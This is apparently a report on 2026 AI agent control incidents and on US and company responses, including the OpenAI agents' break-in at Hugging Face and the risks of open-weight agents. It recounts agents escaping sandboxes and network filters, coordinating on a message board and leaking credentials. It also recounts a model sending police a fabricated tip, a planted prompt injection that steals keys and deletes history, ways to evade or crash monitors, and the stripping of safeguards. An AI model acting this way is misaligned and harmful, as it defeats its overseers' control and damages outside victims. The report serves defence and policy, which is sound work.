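OpenAI found that ordinary instructions and software nearly eliminated the behaviour, which is the strongest evidence for concentrating on configuration. If that result holds up, developers can prevent many incidents without first understanding a model's motives. But the repairs of early July show the weakness of fixing only the setup, because persistent agents with the same goal soon found another route. OpenAI also described the event as an outlier, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that similar behaviour had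 been growing during training.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run in stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network control. Technical controls are supposed to keep these agents off the internet even if they take over a service they can reach. However, some may use a cached service for specific work. OpenAI is also expanding its tests for misaligned behaviour to cover models it never intends to release.

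OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most capable models, and aims to cover every job in which a model has tools. The monitors examine sequences of actions as well as single actions, which should help in cases like the Hugging Face attack, where installing a package or opening a public dataset could look harmless by itself.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alarms page someone who can end the experiment, at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. This addresses the mistake of 27 June by making a pause the normal response when staff are unsure.

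The timetable could still be too slow. On 11 July, agents shared Hugging Face's production credentials on the message board 26 minutes after first extracting internal data from the company. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alarm, and on tools for stopping all runs of a given kind at once.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. It decides case by case which models can run again, and requires restricted environments, network limits, monitoring and review. In August, it said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

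OpenAI's new controls didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when confident that additional safeguards were in place.

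## US incident practices of October 2026 for training and testing agents

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI chose its own repairs, and no other laboratory had to adopt them. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published a common list of precautions for organisations that train or test powerful agents. The list, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), contains ten practices for keeping agents within their limits and for responding when they get out. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence and helps protect government networks.)

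"Super intelligence" in the title means AI, a usage that Executive Order 14434 requires of federal agencies, according to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026).

The voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit that description. The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers, but a shop that uses an agent to handle refunds will get more help from the Singaporean and Australian guidance.

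### What counts as a control incident

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set to define the task or keep people in charge. The limits can be implicit, so an agent can cause a control incident without breaking a written rule. An incident also doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The agencies' examples include moving physical equipment, contacting outsiders and making payments without authorisation. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, because the agent used a token from an unrelated file to do something its instructions prohibited.

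A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. An agent's attempt to reach a forbidden server may be a near-miss if the network blocks it.

The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The July break-in was both a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

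"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An agent that obeys a planted email and forwards ten messages to a stranger is following an adversary's instruction. The agencies therefore don't treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, and the same applies to a backdoored model, which somebody has secretly altered to misbehave.

Distinguishing hijackings from control incidents helps investigators find the cause. After a hijacking, they need to find the attacker and block the route used to get in, whereas after a control incident they need to examine the agent's training, task and containment. The distinction is less useful in the first hour, when staff may see only that an agent is contacting an unfamiliar server. The definition also leaves unclear how to treat pressure from other agents. In July, one agent justified continuing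 partly on the grounds that its peers were doing the same. Those peers weren't adversaries in the usual sense, so the agent's actions presumably still count as uninstructed.

### Preparing for agents that look for gaps

The ten practices fall into five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors |
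| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

The technical controls begin with least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. Any network access should go through a monitored gateway and, where possible, reach only a list of permitted addresses (an allowlist). Agents should communicate with each other only through channels that the operator intended. Where possible, they should also run on infrastructure that the operator uses once and discards. If each agent in the July test had used its own package service, it could not have found traces of other agents there or left them notes.

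Operators should also give agents clear instructions about the scope of their task, and should look for ways an agent could keep itself running or communicate unseen, especially by copying a model's weights or running a model where nobody monitors it.

The agencies tell operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the operators' security. They therefore want people and AI systems to test the controls by attacking them before anyone relies on them. They would use AI attackers only where an attack that went out of scope couldn't harm critical systems. This partly answers the white paper's open question of how to test a sandbox safely, but the agencies leave the question to future work for critical systems.

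Under the second practice, organisations should run drills, set criteria for judging how severe an incident is, give outsiders a way to report incidents, and have independent auditors assess their controls. They should also assess the risks before a training run, test or deployment, and start only if senior leaders are satisfied. One assessment can cover several runs. Clear criteria might have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff let the cyber test continue after a genuine alarm. However, the agencies say they still have to develop a severity score.

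### Watching the agent and protecting the monitor

Under the third practice, the operator defines what each agent may do and then monitors four layers: the model, the scaffold, the host computer and the network. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the measures in detail. One measure is to plant canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has left its intended boundaries. A fake password makes a good canary because no legitimate task requires it.

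The fourth practice is to protect the monitors. Agents shouldn't be able to touch the monitoring software or its logs, and people and AI systems should test the monitors by trying to defeat them. Operators should assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it.

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Shavit and colleagues had feared that monitoring could double the computing cost. The system saves money by using simple classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, and sending only suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators.

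The fifth practice is to preserve the evidence if something goes wrong. Investigators may need the model's weights, the computing environment and time-stamped logs, including tool calls that the scaffold refused. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. The investigation of the July attack didn't meet that standard, because its reviewer was one of the models involved.

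The sixth practice is to shut down the agents involved automatically, revoke the credentials they reached, remove any backdoors they left, and pause similar agents. Operators also need a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it. Otherwise, an agent could escape supervision by crashing its monitor.

### Restarting agents and reporting what happened

Before restarting agents, the operator should rebuild the system from clean copies and check that the monitors, logs, network limits and off switch work. The operator should also show that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. Someone then has to document the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

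When an incident happens during training, the agencies want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. If a laboratory penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it breaking out, the model may learn to stop breaking out, or it may learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies are right to ask for such procedures, but developers don't yet have a dependable way to tell which of the two a model has learned.

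The last three practices concern reporting. The operator should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including owners of systems used only to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. It should meet its legal duties to report to CISA and law enforcement, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. Where appropriate, it should tell the public as early as feasible.

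### What has changed since 2023

Most of the white paper's seven practices return in a stricter form.

| White paper, 2023 | US agencies, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test whether the agent suits the task | Assess the risks before starting, with approval from senior leaders |
| Limit actions and require approval | Use allowlists and restrict contact between agents |
| Set cautious defaults | State the task's scope; recover without reinforcing bad behaviour |
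| Show the user the agent's reasoning and actions | Keep tamper-resistant records for investigators |
| Monitor automatically | Monitor four layers and attack the monitors to test them |
| Make actions traceable | Keep logs that can reconstruct what each agent did |
| Keep an off switch | Shut agents down automatically and pause similar ones |

None of the ten practices centres on a person approving individual actions. The main additions are outside auditors, near-misses, conditions for restarting, and notice to victims and governments. *США разработали протокол* describes the list as a collection of existing methods. This is mostly fair, except for the advice on recovering during training, because ordinary software doesn't learn from having its misbehaviour detected.

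### An escape, hour by hour

Suppose a laboratory is training 200 copies of an agent to make slow programs run faster. The copies can reach the outside world only through a gateway that downloads approved software. One night, a copy gets a task whose data file is missing.

At 01:00, the agent requests the file from a site that isn't on the allowlist, and the gateway blocks the request. Assume that the laboratory only logs this, rather than treating it as a near-miss and pausing the agent. If each copy makes 500 requests a night and 1% are blocked for innocent reasons, such as a mistyped address, pausing after every blocked request would cause 1,000 pauses.

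At 01:20, the agent exploits a flaw in the gateway and takes control of it. This is now a control incident. The agent finds a password stored there and tries it, but the password is a canary, so an alarm goes off. Automatic enforcement could stop the agent and the 199 other copies within a minute. OpenAI's timetable allows 30 minutes for the alert and 30 more to rule out a false alarm, so the agent could keep running until 02:20.

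Suppose the slower response applies. At 01:50, the agent finds a leaked password for a university's server, logs in and copies a data file. The automatic shutdown would have prevented this break-in. A canary is a good trigger for an automatic shutdown because it causes few false alarms, unlike the gateway's refusals.

By 03:00, staff have stopped every copy. They save the logs and the model, revoke the laboratory's own credentials and check whether other copies found the same flaw. They can't change the university's password, so at 04:00 they call the university, which can do that and look for anything else the agent did. Hugging Face had to wait nine days for a similar call from OpenAI.

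Over the following week, the laboratory rebuilds the gateway and replays the agent's actions against it. If the repaired gateway blocks them, senior leaders can consider a restart. They should still have someone look for other flaws, since closing one route didn't stop the agents in July.

### The university's side of the incident

In this example, the university depends on the laboratory to notice the break-in and tell it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the agencies wrote for laboratories and neglected their victims. By its count, four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the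 time.

Victims who are notified late can also lose evidence, because many organisations delete logs after 90 days. Under such a policy, a victim that hears after 84 days, as Australia did, has six days to save the earliest records, and one that hears after four months has already lost them. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which went undetected for 72 days.

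The piece also criticises the four monitoring layers for leaving out identity logs, which record the account or access token an agent used and its permissions. These logs often belong to the organisation that the agent enters, so the agent can't easily falsify them. The university could trace the intruder through its login records even if the laboratory's transcript was wrong.

Mitiga sells security services, so it stands to gain if companies decide to watch their own systems more closely. Its criticism is still sound, though somewhat overstated. The agencies do ask laboratories to notify victims, give outsiders a way to report incidents and revoke compromised credentials. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the agencies also refer readers to separate guidance on protecting identity tokens. But victims need advice they can follow before a laboratory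 notifies them, and the agencies' list for laboratories provides little of it.

### Whether voluntary practices are enough

The agencies did not make any of the ten practices legally binding on laboratories. In July, before the agencies published them, Branch (2026) made a general argument against relying on voluntary measures in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. Companies profit from moving quickly, and Branch doesn't think they should decide for themselves which risks to impose on everyone else.

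Voluntary practices may still acquire legal force. Frances Green, the lawyer who wrote the National Law Review article, expects courts and others to use these practices as a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. She also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Her law firm may gain business from companies that believe this, and she belongs to a task force of NIST's AI consortium. Her prediction is plausible, but lawsuits would come only after the harm had occurred.

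Green also advises companies to consider running investigations under their lawyers' direction, so that they can keep some findings confidential in court. This may be prudent for the company, but it could make it harder to share lessons with victims and the public, as the agencies request.

The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Several of this year's notifications took far longer than that, though a deadline wouldn't help with incidents that nobody has noticed.

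### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, about three weeks before the agencies published their list, OpenAI proposed a different safeguard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies this idea earlier, before a model is ready to deploy. The July attack shows why the timing matters, since most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

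In a safety case, a laboratory has to show that its precautions are sufficient, not just that it has followed a checklist. The laboratory with 200 agents might claim that none of them can reach the internet. It would need evidence for this, such as the gateway's settings and the results of recent attempts to break through. A reviewer could then ask whether anyone had attacked the gateway with a model as capable as the one in training.

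The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what OpenAI wants these documents to cover. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, store transcripts where nobody can alter them, and measure how often models recognise a test. Alarms should reach someone on call and automatically pause the run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't address how employees or customers use the finished model.

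OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough but thought following them fully would be a huge improvement.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It also said the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access, which is stricter than the agencies' allowlist. The company still judges its own evidence, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision.

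### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Outside evaluators could make those judgements more credible. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. An evaluator inside the company could see problems as they develop, such as the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May. The outside investigators of the July attack arrived afterwards and could examine only seven questions. The value of the pledges depends on what the evaluators can see and publish, and on whether they can stop a run.

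On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord may get senior executives to pay attention to safety, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported. The agencies' ten practices give an auditor many more specific things to check than the accord does.

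Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to set them partly by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

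### NIST's planned revisions

NIST is also revising its general advice on responding to incidents. On 2 November it published Internal Report 8621, which summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future work, including clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, and updating SP 800-61, the incident guidance last revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025).

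The update may have two parts, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans to examine how organisations should log what AI systems do.

Some of this work could address the criticisms from Mitiga's co-founder. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants discussed better control of the accounts and permissions agents use. Participants also warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can act through several connected services, so responders may have to revoke its permissions everywhere.

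Prompt injection seems to belong in Part A and an agent's own misbehaviour in Part B. Responders often won't know at first which they are facing, so both parts would need to begin with the same steps: stop the agent, revoke its access and save the logs.

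## Open-weight agents: which practices still work

The main text of OpenAI's 2023 white paper does not discuss open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Several of its seven practices work best when a company controls the user's access to the model. Hadley (2026) explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up those powers over every downloaded copy. An honest deployer can replace many of those powers with its own controls, but someone who wants to misuse an agent has no reason to.

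### Three arrangements that people call open

OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, often comes up in discussions of open agents. It is only a scaffold, so its user chooses the model, which can be closed or open-weight. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenClaw as its main example of an "open agentic system", meaning an agent that outsiders can extend with new tools. The paper's list of such systems includes Claude Code, which normally runs on Anthropic's closed models.

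When someone connects OpenClaw to a closed model, the scaffold sends a prompt to the model's developer at every step. The developer can scan those prompts, and if it refuses to answer them or closes the account, the agent can't continue unless its user finds another model. An agent with an open-weight model doesn't depend on the developer in this way, because the model may run on a hosting company's servers or on machines the user controls.

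| Arrangement | Who can monitor the agent | Who can refuse service | Who can shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source scaffold, closed model | The user, and the developer through the prompts it receives | The developer | The user, or the developer by cutting off the model |
| Open-weight model at a hosting company | The user, and the host through the prompts it receives | The host, though the user can go elsewhere | The user or the host |
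| Open-weight model on the user's machines | The user | Nobody, once the user has the weights | The user |

Websites, banks and other services that the agent uses can also turn it away in all three arrangements, if they recognise it.

A host has nearly the same technical powers over its customers as a closed-model developer has, but they are less effective. Several companies can host the same model, so a customer who loses an account at one can open an account at another. The table shows only what each party could do, and a host may decide not to read its customers' prompts, for privacy or to save money.

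People who run an open-weight model themselves can still depend on another company's servers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used cloud servers with data-centre chips to test GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A cloud company can switch off the servers it rents out, though it may know little about what its customers run on them. If a small model runs on a user's own laptop, no outside company can switch it off.

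### The seven practices compared

A deployer that wants to follow the white paper can apply all seven practices to an open-weight agent, at least in part.

| Practice | What a willing deployer can do | What open weights take away |
|---|---|---|
| Test suitability | Test the exact copy it will use | Assurance that the developer's test results apply to altered copies |
| Limit actions and require approval | Enforce the same limits in the scaffold, tools and network | The developer's power to impose limits |
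| Set cautious defaults | Keep the trained defaults and add written instructions | Protection against others training the defaults away |
| Make the agent legible | Show users the full chain of thought | Very little |
| Monitor automatically | Run a monitor, which can also read the model's internal activity | The developer's own monitoring |
| Make actions traceable | Keep logs and issue identifiers | The developer's record of who holds each account |
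| Keep an off switch | Stop the agent and revoke its credentials | Account bans and recall |

The practices that still work best are those that the scaffold or other ordinary software carries out. A payment system that sends refunds only to the original card will do so whichever model makes the request. Network allowlists, spending limits and narrow credentials also work whichever model is used.

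Legibility may even improve with an open-weight model, because a deployer that runs one receives everything the model writes, not just a summary of its reasoning. The deployer can also examine the model's internal activity. OpenAI's newest monitoring system does this for OpenAI's own models, but outside customers can't. Examining internal activity takes expertise that a small business is unlikely to have, and the full text is only as trustworthy as any other chain of thought.

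Outside auditors can also test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists audits with full access to the model as one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models. An auditor who can only send prompts can't find out how the model would behave after someone altered it.

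Open weights change shutdown more than any other safety practice. A deployer can stop its own open-weight agent as easily as any other, but the model's developer can't stop agents that other people run. The UK AI Security Institute notes that nobody can roll back a model once its weights are public, although halting downloads can slow its spread.

An escaped open-weight agent would also be harder to stop. If an agent built on a closed model broke into another computer, it would still need the developer's servers to work out its next step, unless it had stolen the weights. An open-weight agent could download a fresh copy of its own model from a public site. It would need a machine powerful enough to run the copy, which is a real obstacle for a model like GLM-5.2 but not much of one for a small model.

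### When the deployer is honest

Suppose the kitchen-equipment shop builds its refund agent on an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. The $100 limit, the daily limit and the nightly comparison with the payment company's records work as before. Customers' messages no longer go to an AI company. The model also stays the same until the shop replaces it, so a month of trial results doesn't become outdated when the developer updates or retires the model.

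The same independence leaves the shop with more work. If somebody discovers a phrase that reliably hijacks the model, a closed-model developer can update the model for every customer, but an open-weight developer can only publish a new version and hope that deployers install it. The shop also has to supply its own filters and monitor. It could use another company's closed model as the monitor, but that would send customers' messages to that company.

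Some developers publish filters alongside their open-weight models. Anyone can disable the filters, but the UK AI Security Institute still considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as components that honest companies can build into their products.

The shop can also damage the model's safeguards by accident. To teach the agent its refund policy, the shop might fine-tune the model (train it further) on its past decisions. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. It scored answers from 0 to 1 by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 0.35 on average after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks.

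The researchers tried 40 settings for each kind of training and reported the most harmful one, so a typical company would probably see a smaller effect. They also tested only whether models refused harmful requests. They did not measure whether the refund agent would become more likely to pay a fraudster, so the shop should repeat its own tests after any fine-tuning. The same applies to closed models, which some developers let customers fine-tune through a paid service.

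The shop should also check where its copy of the model came from. An altered copy might refuse fewer requests, which could appeal to a programmer tired of needless refusals, but whoever altered it may also have added hidden behaviour. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper listed complex supply chains among the problems that make the open-weight ecosystem hard to monitor. Researchers are working on ways to trace a modified model back to its original, but for now the shop's safest choice is to download the model directly from its developer.

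With a hosting company, the shop would not need to run its own servers, but the company might configure the model differently. CAISI ran the open-weight models itself and warned that results might differ on a hosting service, especially for security and safeguards. The shop would therefore need to test the agent through the host it planned to use.

### When an outsider hijacks the agent

Chen and colleagues imagine a programmer who asks OpenClaw to summarise recent problem reports on a software project and update its documentation. Following hidden instructions in one of the reports, the agent opens the file that holds the programmer's Amazon cloud credentials, sends them to an outside server and deletes the project's history. The agent runs with the programmer's own privileges, so the computer treats each step as an ordinary action, and the logs contain only legitimate-looking tool calls.

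Nothing in this scenario depends on open weights. Chen and colleagues cite 2025 audits that found exploitable weaknesses in many widely used coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The remedies are narrower access, network limits and separate backups, whatever the model. If an attack got past these controls, the developer's filters might still catch it on a closed model, but only the deployer's own filters could on a self-hosted one.

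The most cited evidence that open-weight agents are easier to hijack comes from CAISI's tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow planted malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models.

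The software developer Eric Hartford objects that CAISI blamed DeepSeek for a weakness that open models generally share. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he argues that CAISI should have tested models such as Llama and Mistral. He attributes DeepSeek's poor results against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) to lower spending on safety training. If the cause is spending rather than open weights, a developer that spent more could publish a safer open-weight model. CAISI included one US open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in the wider evaluation. However, NIST doesn't specify whether gpt-oss was in the hijacking comparison, so that comparison can't separate the effect of open weights from the effect of DeepSeek's training.

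CAISI's July 2026 test of GLM-5.2 is better evidence on this question. CAISI planted attacks in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office where the agents worked. It used 31 publicly known attacks and four malicious tasks for a hijacked agent to carry out. For each model, it found the most effective attack on one set of cases, then measured success on a separate set, which imitates an attacker who practises before striking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

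CAISI then used an automated system to create attacks tailored to each model, trying one candidate after another in five independent runs. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, so it is weaker evidence of how the models would compare on other tasks or delivery methods.

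CAISI tested the closed models with the outside safeguards that ordinary customers get, but tested the open-weight models with none added. This comparison is fair for a company choosing between products as they come. But it can't show whether the closed models themselves were harder to hijack, or how much of the gap a deployer could close by adding filters to GLM-5.2.

The two evaluations together suggest that a twelvefold gap is not inherent to open weights. Closed models also differ greatly from one another. In the Trajectory Labs test, prompt injections succeeded about 200 times as often against OpenAI's model as against Anthropic's latest ones when neither had a reviewer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every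 model at least once, though some much more often than others.

Open weights do give attackers one lasting advantage, the ability to practise in private. A fraudster who knows which model the shop uses can download it and try thousands of refund messages on it. Someone practising on a closed model needs an account, which the developer may close if it notices the attempts. The fraudster's copy won't behave exactly like the shop's agent, because the shop has its own instructions and perhaps its own fine-tuning, but attacks often carry over between models. CAISI found that attacks that worked on more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones.

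A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly, which is one reason NIST recommends testing hijacking attacks more than once. If each message has an independent 1% chance of fooling the refund agent, 100 messages have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Sending all 100 to the shop might set off an alarm, but an attacker who had first tested them on their own copy of the model could send only the message that worked. The shop's limits on each refund and on the daily total would still cap the loss.

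### When the user is malicious

A user who wants to do harm won't apply any of the seven practices voluntarily. The model's refusals may hinder them, but users of open-weight models can remove those refusals.

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety company, tested how easily safeguards can be removed from open-weight models. The Irish Times published the Financial Times' account as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times used freely available software to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about lethal doses of ricin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about spreading chlorine gas indoors and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

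These tests show that a non-specialist can remove the safeguards quickly, but they don't measure how much harm the altered models could do. The article doesn't give the number of questions or report whether an expert checked the answers. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own rigorously before release. The software's creator claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Casper had earlier counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that their makers had explicitly trained to lack safeguards.

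*TamperBench* (Hossain et al.), a more systematic study led by the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI, tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of alteration. It counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one alteration raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, reached 0.88 and 0.93 in preliminary tests.

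Five of the 21 models had extra training meant to resist such changes, but this training mostly failed. One of the better defences lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original.

When Hossain and colleagues dropped the requirement to keep 90% of the general score, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, so it complied with harmful requests but would have been little use to a criminal. Even a small loss could matter more for agents than for chatbots, because errors add up over a long task. If an alteration cut an agent's reliability from 99% to 98% per step, its chance of completing a 50-step task would fall from about 61% to 36%. The researchers tested answers to single requests, so their results don't show how much an altered agent would lose.

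The attacks worked on models from several developers, so the problem is not limited to one badly trained model. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the project's leaders, cautions that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. Closed models may be just as easy to retrain, but their developers decide who can retrain them and on what. Developers lose that control when they release a model's weights.

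Unaltered models also differ in how often they refuse. A version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.64 for harmfulness before any tampering. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that required building working attacks on known software flaws. A user who described the work neutrally might not need to tamper with the model. These results are specific to those models, and their developers could train the next versions to refuse more.

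The danger an altered agent poses depends on what the model can do. To estimate this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI researchers trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, they gathered tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag exercises, in which it had to break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

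The altered copies still performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that was below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) states that OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached the "High" level.

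This is the most useful of the removal tests for judging agents, because it measured what an altered model could do as well as what it would agree to. It also simulated a skilled attacker, since OpenAI used its own training tools. But the company was judging its own product, and the conclusion applies only to that model in 2025. People may later make gpt-oss more capable with better scaffolds and tools, and OpenAI can't recall it if they do.

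Newer open-weight models are more capable. British and US government testers found in 2026 that Kimi K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. It completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by several months, but that gap doesn't protect a small company that hasn't fixed its old security flaws.

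Removing harmful material from a model's training data is a safeguard that is harder to strip out, because the model never learns the material. In work by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this was more than ten times as effective at resisting later harmful training as defences added once the model was built. The method suits specialised knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. It would probably do less against an agent that sends scam emails or breaks into computers, because those jobs rely on the same writing and programming skills that make the agent useful. An agent with web access might also look up some of what its training left out.

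When a malicious user runs an altered model at home, the only remaining checks are those that other people and organizations control. A bank can hold a suspicious payment, a website can demand an identifier, and a company can repair its own systems. If the user relies on a hosting or cloud company, that company can close the user's account.

Closed weights don't reliably keep such users out either. Chen and colleagues cite a September 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group reportedly used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, with the agent carrying out most steps by itself. But the group depended on Anthropic's model, so the company could detect the campaign and cut off access. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer couldn't have done either.

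## Proposals for open-weight agents and the objections to them

Because a developer can't recall published weights, some proposals for safer open-weight agents apply before release, while the developer still controls every copy. Others rely on companies that an agent may need later, such as hosts, chip owners and banks. None of them would stop a skilled person who already has a capable model and a machine to run it on. They differ in how many other people they would stop and how much they would burden everyone else.

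### How long defenders have

Defenders can learn from closed models what open ones will soon be able to do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its general measure of ability.

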